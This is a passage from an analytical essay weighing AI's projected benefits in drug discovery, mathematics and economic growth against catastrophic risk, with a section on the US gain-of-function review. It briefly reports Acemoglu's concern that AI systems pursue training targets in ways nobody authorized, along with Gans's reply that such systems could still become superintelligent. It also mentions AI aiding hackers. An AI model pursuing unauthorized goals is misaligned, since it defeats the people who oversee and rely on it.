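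The life-span prediction is a different kind of error. American life expectancy was about 77 years in 2000 and about 79 in 2024, so it would have to rise 11 years in six to reach 90 by 2030. Genetics turned out to be more complicated than Collins had hoped. He and his colleagues expected five to ten genes, "and perhaps more", to influence diabetes. Researchers have since linked type 2 diabetes to more than 600 regions of the genome, most of which change a person's risk only slightly. Because there are so many weak effects, predictions for individuals are poor and drug developers have no obvious target.

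Forecasts about the tools were the most accurate, though sometimes too cautious. The cost of sequencing DNA fell about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009. Collins explained the contrast with a "First Law of Technology", the idea that people overestimate the short-term effects of new technologies and underestimate the long-term ones. In 2010 he told HealthDay that most of the revolution was 10 to 20 years away. The law fits gene therapy fairly well, but people can also use it to excuse any forecast that has not yet come true.

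### A century of progress in a decade

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a much larger forecast in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* summarizes the predicted results, which include preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Amodei counts the years from the arrival of "powerful AI", roughly a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and running in millions of copies. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, so it is too early to say that the forecast has failed.

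He starts by observing that a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing and cheap sequencing, drive much of the progress in biology. A few researchers make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. If so, AI could supply much more of this scarce skill and make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

Amodei concedes several bottlenecks. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, new laboratory hardware takes time to design and build, and clinical trials take years. Data may be missing, and laws and habits can slow progress further. He is therefore very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one. But he thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly, and that a very effective drug needs less testing. His example is the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators authorized within about nine months.

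The vaccines could be tested faster than most treatments because companies enrolled tens of thousands of volunteers during a pandemic, and enough of them caught the virus within months to show that the vaccines worked. Researchers testing a drug against ageing would have to wait for the untreated group to grow old, however good the drug was. They could measure an early sign of ageing in the blood instead, but first they would have to establish that changing it makes people live longer.

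Slow trials delay treatments more than they limit their number. With enough patients and money, companies could test a thousand AI-designed drugs at the same time. But five to ten years is barely enough to take a drug from discovery to approval once, and a century of ordinary progress includes many such cycles, with researchers learning from one generation of treatments before they design the next. Amodei's timetable is therefore more believable for knowledge and drug candidates than for medicines that patients can take.

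### The record of AI-discovered drugs

As of November 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug discovered by AI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the biotechnology company Nimbus discovered and the Japanese company Takeda is developing. In its two main phase III trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027. Nimbus used machine learning and physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug" for a compound identified in 2020.

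Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, fits the label better because AI found both the target protein and the molecule that acts on it. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. Discovery took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years. In a phase II trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. Phase III began in September 2026, with results due in October 2029. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase III if all goes well.

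Rentosertib entered phase I trials in 2021. If it is approved in 2029 or 2030, its trials and approval will have taken eight or nine years, and AI will have shortened drug development from about 13 years to about 10. If discovery had taken no time, patients would have received the drug only another year and a half sooner.

AI could also raise the share of drugs that succeed. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* cites counts by Jayatunga and colleagues, who found 75 AI-discovered compounds that had entered trials since 2015. Of the 24 with phase I results, 21 had succeeded, or about 87%, compared with a historical rate of 40% to 65%. In phase II, 4 out of 10 had succeeded, which is about the industry's usual rate. Because these samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 68% to 97% for phase I and from 12% to 74% for phase II.

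*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible reason for the difference between the phases. Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule behaves well in the body, which AI seems good at predicting. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps the patient, which depends on biology that nobody fully understands. Other researchers suspect that AI had little to do with the phase I results, because AI companies have mostly chosen familiar targets that carry less risk of unexpected problems. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that many of the results came from the companies themselves, which use the label "AI-discovered" loosely.

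If the phase I advantage is real and success rates in later phases stayed the same, a rise in phase I success from 65%, the top of the historical range, to 87% would lift the overall chance of success from 8.5% to about 11.4%. That would yield about a third more approved drugs from the same number of candidates, which would be valuable but far short of a tenfold acceleration.

Several AI-discovered drug candidates have failed. Development of DSP-1181, Exscientia and Sumitomo's drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, stopped after phase I. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes the failure of Verge Genomics's candidate for the nerve disease ALS in an early trial. These failures are weak evidence about AI, since roughly nine in ten drug candidates fail anyway.

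A more serious limitation is that the record describes old AI. Companies designed the drugs now in late trials with systems far weaker than those of 2026, and the drugs that today's systems design will not have phase III results for years. For now, the evidence on newer systems comes from the laboratory. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, which usually requires specialized biology software. Designs based on GPT-6.2's work showed signs of binding to all five targets, although specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

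A success rate of 11% is useful at this stage because a laboratory can test many designs and keep the few that work. But binding to a target is an early step in drug development, before anyone knows whether the protein is safe or helps patients. Even AI enthusiasts in the industry doubt the largest claims. Dogum (2026), in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, hopes for better and faster drugs but is "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases within ten years.

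### Proofs and treatments

In mathematics, forecasters have made the opposite mistake. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the typical respondent thought AI was more than a decade away from solving a famous open problem comparable to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026) describes these proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

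Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Checking was fast because a proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion. If each step follows from earlier ones, the theorem is true, and it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how. People only need to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

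Nobody can check a treatment this way, because even a perfect description of a molecule leaves out most of what it will do in thousands of different bodies over many years. Researchers have to give it to people and wait. Better simulations could replace some of this testing. Collins predicted that by 2030 a full computer model of a human cell would replace many laboratory experiments. But a patient is much more complicated than a cell, and regulators would want years of successful predictions before accepting a simulation in place of a trial.

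The proofs are therefore good evidence that AI can now do some kinds of research, far sooner than experts expected, and a reason to think Amodei may be right about the supply of ideas. They are much weaker evidence that patients will get treatments sooner. Fields where results are easy to check, such as mathematics and much of programming, will probably benefit first, which also matters for forecasts of economic growth.

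### A study that MIT disowned

For a few months, the best evidence that AI speeds up practical invention seemed to come from materials science. In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a large American company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order. The tool supposedly led to 44% more materials discovered, 39% more patent filings and 17% more new product prototypes. The paper attracted attention because it seemed to trace the benefit from a research tool to a product, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it.

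In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public discussion. Acemoglu and Autor also disowned it. The usual corrections for optimism would not have helped, because the study's design looked close to ideal and the problem was in the data. The paper did not name the company, so outside researchers could not check the company's records. Drug companies, by contrast, must register most trials in advance and let regulators inspect the results, which is slow but makes it harder to claim a false benefit. Without the study, the effect of AI on materials discovery is unknown, and could still be large.

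### Who lives long enough to benefit

Twenty years is a realistic lag between a discovery and a treatment. Scientists identified the BRCA1 breast cancer gene in 1994, and the FDA approved the first drug aimed at tumours with BRCA mutations in 2014. The lag was also 20 years for the blindness that Luxturna treats, and 23 years for cystic fibrosis, where the first such drug helped only a small minority of patients. These discoveries all led to treatments, but after researchers traced Huntington's disease to chromosome 4 in 1983, patients went decades without a treatment that slowed it.

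At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 1.2 billion people will die in the next 20 years, or roughly one in seven people now alive. None of them would benefit from a treatment that took 20 years to arrive. The share is much higher among older people, since only about three in ten Americans aged 70 live to 90. Patients with a fatal disease have the least time. Half of those with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis die within about three to five years of diagnosis, so few of the people who had it when Insilico began its search will live to take rentosertib, even if its development goes well.

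Every year cut from the lag would let about 60 million more people live until a new treatment arrives, though not all of them would need it. More powerful AI is one way to shorten the lag, but governments could also pay for larger trials, help companies recruit patients faster and let regulators review results as they come in. If trials are the main bottleneck, these reforms could bring forward much of the benefit with existing AI. The baseline for measuring what a more dangerous system would add should therefore include them.

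A long lag also means that some people who bear the risk would not live to benefit. A catastrophe soon after the launch of a powerful AI system would kill a 70-year-old and a 10-year-old alike, but if none occurred, the 10-year-old would be far more likely to live long enough to receive the treatments that justified the launch. The lag therefore lowers the risk worth accepting on the person-affecting view, especially for modest benefits, but on the impersonal view, gains to generations born in the meantime still count.

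## Forecasts of AI's contribution to economic growth

AI could affect economic growth sooner than life expectancy, because companies can start using better software the day it comes out, while new medicines must first go through clinical trials. Forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth range from less than 0.1 to almost 30 percentage points.

Growth here means growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. American GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which doubles incomes every 35 years. One extra percentage point of growth, or about 3% a year, would double them every 23 years.

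### Adding up the savings

The best-known cautious forecast comes from Acemoglu. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He reached this figure by multiplying four numbers, which appear in MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*:

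- Tasks that AI could do or help with make up 20% of GDP.
- Businesses will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years, which brings the affected share of GDP down to 4.6%.
- AI will cut the labour cost of those tasks by 27% on average, and 27% of 4.6% is 1.24%.
- Labour accounts for 53.5% of the value of the tasks, and 53.5% of 1.24% is 0.66%.

The gain averages about 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early studies of AI at work covered tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for harder tasks lowers his estimate to less than 0.53% over the full ten years.

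The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula. They assumed that AI affects 60% of GDP, that half of the affected tasks will be profitable to automate, that the saving is 40% and that labour's share is 57%. The product is 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. None of their inputs is more than three times Acemoglu's, but the differences multiply, and the result is ten times as large.

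Another comparison, by Adhikari (2026) in *AI Economics*, attributes most of the disagreement to different estimates of how much faster people work with AI. In laboratory experiments, people finish tasks 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, while estimates based on Anthropic's records of how customers use its models are 9 to 12 times. The higher estimates would add 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points to annual growth. They probably overstate the average gain, since people choose to give AI the tasks it does best. The experiments tend to understate it, because many of them tested models that are now years out of date.

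Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. For the United States, they estimated 1.5 points a year, according to *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025). They expected AI to replace 7% of American workers and to help another 63% do their jobs. The ten years begin only once businesses have widely adopted AI, so the forecast has no start date.

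*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's research institute, describes three scenarios for 2030. In the modest one, AI does 4% of the economy's tasks and GDP is 1.6% larger than it would be without AI, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). In the substantial scenario, AI does 12% of tasks and GDP is 8.3% larger. In the extreme scenario, it does nearly a third, GDP is 32% larger, and unemployment is close to 12%. Anton Korinek, who leads the work, stresses the speed of adoption. He told Michigan Public that AI will have no economic impact "if the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it" (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact*, 2026). The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so they cannot be used to calculate the expected benefit that a decision about risk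 requires.

Apart from the extreme scenario, these estimates describe savings on work that people already do. They mostly leave out new products and faster scientific research, which could matter far more over several decades.

### Weak links

Over a longer period, growth depends on how far the tasks that AI cannot do limit total output. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, two of them spent on software. If AI makes the software instantly, the project still takes 98 hours, and the team can complete only about 2% more projects a year. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this reasoning to the whole economy and calls the remaining tasks "weak links".

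In their model, if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the result matches the example above. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so free and unlimited software would make the country about 2% richer.

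Jones and Tonetti then consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.5, output rises by 50%. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, it rises by only about 19%. At 0.75 it more than triples, and at 1 it becomes infinite, because enough of one input can always make up for a lack of another. Even if machines took over 95% of the economy, a σ of 0.3 would limit output to about 3.6 times its present level. The other 5% might include rewiring old houses, teaching kindergarten and caring for dementia patients at night.

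Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, with automation and research speeding each other up. If machines improve at the rate typical of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that scenario, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

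The slow simulation depends on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in the past, a step they describe as "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Basing the forecast on history also assumes that the tasks AI finds hard will stay hard for a long time. The mathematical proofs of November 2026 give reason to doubt this, since they came far sooner than experts expected. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of the reasoning but expects automation to come earlier, with growth of at least 30% by 2040.

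*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses the same reasoning to warn about AI's dangers. Weak links delay the benefits of AI because nearly all of them must be removed before growth takes off, but an attacker has to break only one. AI that is superhuman at programming might add little to GDP while helping a criminal hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If so, the risk would arrive before most of the benefit, which weakens the case for going ahead.

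### Explosive growth

A few economists and AI researchers think growth could reach 30% a year, at which output doubles in less than three years. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* is the best-known study of this possibility. (The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving was then called Open Philanthropy.)

In an ordinary economy, new equipment brings diminishing returns because there are only so many workers to operate it. If machines could do every task, doubling the number of machines would double output. Suppose such a country invests 20% of its output, each $2.50 of machinery produces $1 of output a year, and 5% of the machinery wears out annually. Output would grow by 20%/2.5 − 5%, or 3% a year, which is an ordinary rate. If better designs then made the machines four times as productive, growth would be 20%/0.625 − 5%, or 27%. Since the machines would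 also do the research that improves them, growth could keep accelerating.

This result requires machines to do practically all essential work, including physical work and research. If people remained necessary for a few tasks, those weak links would again limit growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, so the speed of automation matters as well as its final extent.

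The historical evidence is ambiguous. Growth has been steady for more than a century but was far slower before that, and Coefficient Giving argues in its study that 120 steady years are not enough to rule out another acceleration. However, *Transformative growth with AI is likely*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out that explosive growth would require enormous increases in the consumption of food, energy and housing. Ten years of 20% growth would equal about 92 years of growth at the ordinary rate. Some of this growth could be in better medicine or entertainment, which need fewer materials, but AI cannot create more land, and power stations take years to build.

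### The forecasts side by side

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology" that may change the world as much as electricity did but will spread only as fast as organizations can adapt to it. They give no growth figure, but Jones interprets their view as a continuation of 2% growth and adds that AI could still be very valuable in that case. Electricity, engines and computers never lifted growth above 2% for long, but growth would probably have slowed without a supply of such inventions. A technology that keeps growth at 2% therefore brings a real benefit if the alternative is an economy that is running out of ideas.

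The table converts each forecast into extra percentage points of annual growth. The figures from Acemoglu and from Aghion and Bunel are for productivity, and the others are for output or income. When productivity rises, GDP usually rises somewhat more, because businesses respond by investing.

| Forecast | Original figure | Extra points a year | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% over 10 years | 0.07 | Few tasks are profitable to automate within a decade |
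| Aghion and Bunel | 6.8% over 10 years | 0.7 | AI affects most of the economy |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% over 10 years | 0.7 | Businesses adopt AI widely |
| Korinek and colleagues, three scenarios | 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% by 2030 | 0.3, 1.3 or 4.6 | Speed of progress and adoption |
| Normal technology | Growth stays near 2% | 0 above trend | Organizations change slowly |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | 13% by 2060 | 0.3 | Machines improve as they have since 1950 |
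| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Nearly 10% growth in 2040 | Nearly 8 in 2040 | All machines improve like computers |
| Explosive growth | 30% a year | 28 | Machines can do practically all work |

The estimates of savings assume that AI is a tool for existing jobs, while the models of explosive growth assume that it is a new workforce that can reproduce. This difference explains most of the gap between them, and better data on today's chatbots will not show which assumption is right.

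### What economists and forecasters expect

The most thorough recent survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), which compares the forecasts of academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. In every group, the median respondent expected large advances in AI by 2030 but annual GDP growth of only 2.5%. That is 0.5 percentage points above the typical medium-term prediction from government agencies and private forecasters (2.0%) and 0.8 points above their typical long-term prediction (1.7%). An Anthropic survey of nearly 11,000 people found that the average respondent expected a significant boost to growth and serious disruption for workers in the most affected fields.

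Median forecasts agree, but there is a dispute about what would follow if AI became much more capable. According to Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), economists and technologists have stayed far apart even when offered incentives to find common ground. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement mainly to weak links, which economists consider a serious constraint.

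Using these survey figures to weigh a risk could count the danger twice. Some of the economists considered the chance of war, social collapse or extinction when they forecast growth, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. A forecast that already allows for catastrophe understates the value of success, V₁ in the break-even formula, because the formula subtracts the danger separately.

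### The data to late 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That is close to the average since the Second World War and at the low end of the range for the past two years. It rules out a very large effect from AI so far, unless something else was holding productivity back. It doesn't show whether Acemoglu's forecast or Goldman Sachs's is more accurate, because productivity growth often varies by more than a percentage point from one year to the next, and nobody knows what it would have been without AI.

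GDP grew much faster in the same quarter, at an annual rate of 4.3% (about 1.1% over the three months), according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November. The upward revision reflected consumer spending and the rapid construction of data centres, which counts towards GDP even if the data centres never prove useful.

Goldman Sachs estimates this investment at 1.8% of American GDP in 2026, 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028, according to Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026). The increase of 0.7% of GDP from 2026 to 2027 would add about 0.7 percentage points to growth. If investment was rising at the same pace in the third quarter of 2026, it accounted for roughly a sixth of the 4.3% growth. The true share is smaller if many of the chips came from abroad, since imports do not count as American output. The boost will fade once spending levels off, even at a very high level, because only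 increases in spending add to growth.

Evidence of productivity gains at individual companies is also weak. In a July 2026 essay, available in Chinese in Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), Acemoglu cites several studies that found no marked rise in productivity after companies adopted AI. He expects AI to completely take over less than 5% of work in the next ten years.

### Why early data can mislead

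Earlier technologies also took decades to show up in the statistics. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, but electricity took about 50 years to transform factories and city life. In factories built for steam power, one large engine drove all the machines. To get the full benefit of electricity, owners had to put a small motor on each machine and rearrange the building, and some moved to new sites. Computers were similarly slow. In 1987, long after large companies had bought them, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

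Measured productivity can even fall at first. While a company retrains its staff and redesigns its work, it pays for hours that produce nothing for sale, and statisticians don't count the new skills and methods as output. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) cites research that calls this dip and the rise that follows a J-curve.

Some technologies disappoint even after they work. Acemoglu's example is Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that recognized speech with 95% accuracy in 1997. Consumers got very little from the technology for another 20 years because of company takeovers, poor marketing and compatibility problems.

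AI might spread faster than electricity did, since most office workers already have the computers they need to use it. It is also improving much faster. Jones reports that in mid-2026 the best models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person 12 hours, compared with 11 minutes two years earlier. Both facts make a long lag less certain, but the evidence of improvement comes from programming, where success is unusually easy to check.

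The history of electricity is a good reason not to treat the ordinary productivity figures of 2026 as proof that AI will disappoint. The figures are not evidence of a coming boom either, because they would look the same if no boom came.

### What GDP leaves out

Even a perfect GDP forecast would be a poor estimate of AI's benefits. GDP counts goods at the price people pay for them, so it misses most of the value of anything free. If a patient gets good advice from a free chatbot instead of paying a doctor $100, GDP falls by $100 although the patient is better off. Better health is the largest benefit that GDP might miss. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that several more decades of healthy life could matter more to people than any effect on growth.

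GDP also counts some spending to prevent or repair harm as if it were a gain. If criminals use AI to attack hospitals, the money that hospitals spend on network security and on repairing the damage adds to GDP, though patients are no better off than before the attacks began.

GDP also doesn't show who receives the money. In the extreme scenario for 2030, output is 32% higher. If workers would otherwise receive 60% of output, the share used in the Anthropic calculations, their total pay would fall if their share dropped below about 45%. Workers' share is already low. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of American income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in December, which put the year on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. AI may have contributed, but the decline started long before chatbots. The owners who gain most tend to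 be rich already, so each extra dollar adds less to their wellbeing than it would to a poorer person's.

The gains from earlier technologies were not automatically shared. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, the economist Joshua Gans summarizes their view that the gains from mass production became widely shared only after the Second World War, when new service jobs multiplied and trade unions were strong. If AI replaces workers without creating comparable jobs, a given rise in GDP would do less good.

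Research on AI and wellbeing shows how much these omissions could matter. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 768 studies in this area, of which 44% were mainly positive and 46% mainly negative. Most studies of income and health were optimistic, while 57% of those on inequality were pessimistic. Over half the studies were conceptual, so these percentages reflect researchers' opinions more than measured effects. The search for studies also ended in 2024.

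Using growth to justify a risk therefore requires two uncertain estimates, one of AI's effect on GDP and one of GDP's effect on wellbeing. With the value of life from the first section, a lasting income gain of 0.66% would justify a one-off risk of death of about 0.15%, and a gain of 7% would justify a risk of about 1.6%. Both risks are below the 5% chance that the median AI researcher gave for extinction or a similar disaster.

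### Acemoglu and Gans on how to get the benefits

*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects the questions about AI that Acemoglu posted on Twitter in October 2026 and Gans's answer to each. Acemoglu suspects that AI companies are producing "distorted intelligence", systems that pursue their training targets in ways that nobody authorized. He compares them to a house of cards that becomes more likely to collapse as people demand more from it. If he is right, the largest growth forecasts are too high, because a business can't hand over a whole job to a system that fails unpredictably.

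Gans replies that a system can be both distorted and superintelligent, a combination AI safety researchers have long feared. On this view, unreliability doesn't prevent AI from becoming very capable, and the danger can grow along with the benefit.

Acemoglu and Gans disagree more sharply about the remedy. Acemoglu would restrict AI to safe areas and treat it more like a laboratory pathogen than an everyday tool. Gans objects that this would stop most people from experimenting and leave discovery to a few organizations. He thinks ordinary users would never have had AI if such restrictions had been in place from the start. He admits to a bias, since he has an interest in an AI teaching assistant that strict rules might have blocked. The history of electricity partly supports him, because thousands of factory owners had to work out for themselves how to use motors well.

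How much benefit would be lost by restricting access to advanced AI depends on where the benefits come from. If most of them come from medical research, a few closely supervised laboratories could produce much of the gain. If they come from millions of businesses finding small improvements, the restrictions would block most of them.

Acemoglu also believes that companies could get more from AI by building different products. He wants tools that help workers do things they couldn't do before, such as software that predicts which problems a pupil will struggle with so that the teacher can help. He thinks the industry prefers to replace people because of its business models and its fixation on human-level machines. If such tools brought more benefit with less autonomy, they would belong in the baseline against which the benefits of riskier AI are measured.

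Gans prefers to deal with harms after they appear. In *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in *Economic Policy*, he argues that some harms, such as misinformation and disruption to education, are hard to assess until people use AI in the real world, so adopting it early lets society benefit sooner and learn about the harms sooner. This is a strong argument for early adoption when society can reverse the harms, but not when the harm is extinction.

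## The United States review of gain-of-function research

Waiting for harms to appear before dealing with them, as Gans suggests for AI, would be reckless with a virus that could start a pandemic. Gain-of-function research alters pathogens to study how they might become more dangerous. Scientists hope to learn from it which natural strains to watch and how to make better vaccines and drugs. But an altered virus could escape from the laboratory, or someone could misuse the published results. From 2014 to 2017, the American government stopped funding some of this research while it weighed the benefits against the chance of a pandemic.

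The controversy began when two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, created bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between mammals. Influenza researchers voluntarily suspended some of this work in 2012. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories had a series of safety lapses. None involved gain-of-function experiments, but they reduced confidence that laboratories would always contain dangerous viruses.

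On 17 October 2014, the US government paused new funding for studies likely to make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, how to judge such research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits. According to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, the contract was worth $1.1 million and the draft assessment, released in December 2015, ran to 1,001 pages.

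### How Gryphon assessed the two sides

Rocco Casagrande led the study and presented its results to the board in January 2016. Gryphon calculated the risk of an accident by multiplying three quantities: the probability that someone outside the laboratory's containment becomes infected, the probability that the resulting outbreak escapes local control, and the harm a global outbreak would cause (Casagrande, 2016, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*). It estimated these with computer models of laboratory accidents and of how diseases spread.

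Reliable data on laboratory accidents barely existed, so most of the results were relative. Gryphon could estimate how much more dangerous an altered virus was than a natural one, but not how dangerous the natural one was. Suppose a laboratory pandemic would kill 10 million people and that altering a virus makes that pandemic ten times as likely. The alteration adds nine expected deaths a year if the original yearly probability was one in 10 million, but 9,000 if it was one in 10,000.

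The results also depended on which natural virus Gryphon chose for comparison. For pandemic flu it used the 1918 strain, which is so dangerous that few alterations could make it much worse. The NSABB working group pointed out in *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) that a milder strain would have made the same experiments look riskier.

To assess the benefits, Gryphon collected the published arguments on both sides, contacted the people who had made them and interviewed researchers. It then asked whether another method could provide each benefit. It did not estimate how likely any benefit was or how many lives it might save. The working group would have liked numbers but accepted that an assessment without them might be the best anyone could do with the available information. It concluded that "no direct comparison of risk to benefit"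 was possible for a proposed project.

The assessment gave numbers for the risks but no baseline, and it gave no numbers for the benefits, so neither could go into a break-even calculation. People often say that it measured the risks and only described the benefits, which is only half right. The three-year pause was a chance to collect the missing data on accidents, but in 2016 the working group was still recommending that the government consider a system for collecting it.

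### Which benefits needed the research

Gryphon's comparison with other methods was more useful. The table gives its main findings on vaccines and drugs, surveillance for dangerous natural strains, and basic knowledge.

| Benefit | Could other methods provide it? |
|---|---|
| Making enough effective flu vaccine | No, and no other approach could improve production soon |
| Developing new antiviral drugs and getting them approved | No, because developers need to know how viruses might become resistant |
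| Laboratory animals that develop coronavirus disease as people do | No |
| Deciding which flu drugs to recommend | Yes |
| Judging which animal flu viruses threaten people | Mostly, though this research helps when a virus first emerges |
| Understanding how coronaviruses adapt to new species | Partly |

The other methods include computer models, experiments on isolated parts of a virus, and studies of natural or weakened strains. Some are safer than others, since a natural strain can infect people and a computer model cannot. The working group noted that Gryphon had examined the benefits of these alternatives more thoroughly than their risks.

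Much of the benefit that only gain-of-function research could provide came from its less dangerous forms. The working group saw no significant risk in making weakened vaccine strains grow better or in adapting human viruses to laboratory animals, and these experiments had the clearest unique benefits. Making bird flu more contagious in mammals was much riskier, and experts disagreed about whether it helped surveillance. For pandemic flu, Gryphon found few unique benefits.

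A single verdict on all gain-of-function research would have counted the benefits of fairly safe experiments in favor of dangerous ones. Forecasts of AI's benefits can mislead in the same way. When specialized software can design new medicines, those medicines are a reason to build a far more powerful general system only if that system would produce better ones or produce them sooner.

### Counting only what safer methods cannot provide

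Gryphon's approach suggests that an assessment of any risky technology should count only the benefits that no safer route provides. This applies the baseline from the first section, with the safer route as the alternative.

Suppose a technology would make life 10% better, and a safer method with no risk of catastrophe would make it 8% better. The break-even risk for the dangerous technology is 1 − 1.08/1.10, or about 1.8%, compared with 9% if there were no safer method. If the technology's true gain is 9% rather than the forecast 10%, the break-even risk drops to 0.9%. The overestimate therefore doubles the risk that seems acceptable, though it would hardly matter if there were no safer method. A safer method also sharply lowers the acceptable risk when the benefit is enormous, as in the earlier comparison between launching AI now and launching it later.

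If the safer method would take five years longer, the benefit of the riskier one during those five years is unique to it and should count under the test. A safer method that nobody will fund is not a real alternative. A unique benefit may still be small, so deciding how much risk it can justify requires first estimating its size.

### The dispute over the benefits

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch was among the most prominent critics of experiments that create new viruses able to cause a pandemic. In 2014 he and Alison Galvani argued that supporters of the experiments had overstated the benefits. They said that knowing which changes made one laboratory strain contagious did not reliably show which natural strains would become so, and that surveillance was too slow and patchy for this knowledge to be of much use. They thought safer research would do more for vaccines and drugs.

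Gryphon's results partly support Lipsitch. Casagrande reported that data from other methods contributed more than gain-of-function data to assessing pandemic risk, and the working group thought surveillance would need other advances before it could benefit fully from the research. But Casagrande also reported that the research could guide the choice of strains for vaccines made before a pandemic begins. Lipsitch's argument does not apply to all gain-of-function research, because flu vaccine production depends on some of it, but he was mainly objecting to the most dangerous experiments.

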